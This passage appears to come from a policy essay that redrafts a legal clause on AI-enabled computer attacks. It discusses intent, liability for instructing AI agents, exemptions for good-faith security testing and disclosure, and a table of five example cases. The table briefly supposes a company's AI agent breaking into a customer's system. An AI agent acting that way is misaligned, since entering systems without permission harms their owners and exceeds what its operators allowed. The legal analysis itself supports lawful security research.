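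Agents also make it easier for people to avoid learning about their customers' plans. At the hearing in the Perplexity case, according to Stockopedia, a judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Suppose customers tell an agent that runs a seller's shop whom they plan to attack. If the seller never reads the conversations, he can deny knowing of any particular plan. The redraft treats him as knowing what the agent's records show if he used the agent to avoid finding out. This rule would not apply to a repository host who uses an AI moderator to remove spam, because he has no such purpose.

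### The redrafted clause and five cases

Together, these choices produce a clause that is about four times as long:

A clause on AI-enabled attacks could spare legitimate work by limiting the offence to two groups. The first is people who assist an attack, or supply information or a tool for one, and either intend an attack or know that the recipient plans one. The second is people who sell a tool designed mainly for such attacks while knowing that buyers use it for them. An attack would mean entering or interfering with a computer, with an AI model's help, without permission from somebody entitled to give it, and breaking terms of service would not by itself end permission. The clause would not apply to reports of a flaw or incident to a public authority or to those who can fix it. Nor would it apply to publishing a flaw after its owner has had a reasonable time to fix it, unless the author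 intends readers to carry out attacks. It would also exempt tests that aim only to find flaws, take no more data than necessary and lead to a prompt report of any flaw, as well as help with such tests. Once there was evidence of an exception, the prosecution would have to disprove it. People would be responsible for what an AI agent does on their instructions or with their permission, and anyone who used an agent to avoid learning of a recipient's plans would count as knowing what its records show. Anyone harmed by an attack could sue the offender, but the cost of fixing a flaw would count as harm only if the fix was necessary to stop that offender.

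A researcher without a lawyer may find the original easier to understand because it is shorter, even though it is worse for her. The redraft also changes only this clause, so a tester who enters a computer without permission still has to worry about access law.

The redraft deals least well with someone who posts a working attack without warning anybody and doesn't care who uses it. A legislature could fine people who publish attack code before telling the owner, but that would also penalise a researcher who goes public at once because criminals are already exploiting the flaw and users need to protect themselves.

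| Person | What the person does | Original clause | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | Checks a clinic's booking page uninvited with a colleague's AI agent, stops at the first exposed record and tells the clinic | Liable for the report; the colleague is liable for lending the agent | Neither is liable |
| Repository host | Stores methods of attack for 10,000 readers and suspects that some are criminals | Liable | Not liable, unless he learns that a particular reader plans an attack and keeps supplying that reader |
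| Careless publisher | Posts a working attack the day he finds it, indifferent to who uses it | Liable if he suspects misuse | Not liable |
| Seller of attack tools | Sells a break-in kit to anonymous buyers and knows what they do with it | Liable | Liable, though a convincing disguise as training software may save him |
| Company reporting its own failure | Tells a regulator how its agent broke into a customer's system | Liable if it suspects that the details could help an attacker | Not liable for the report, but still answerable for the break-in |
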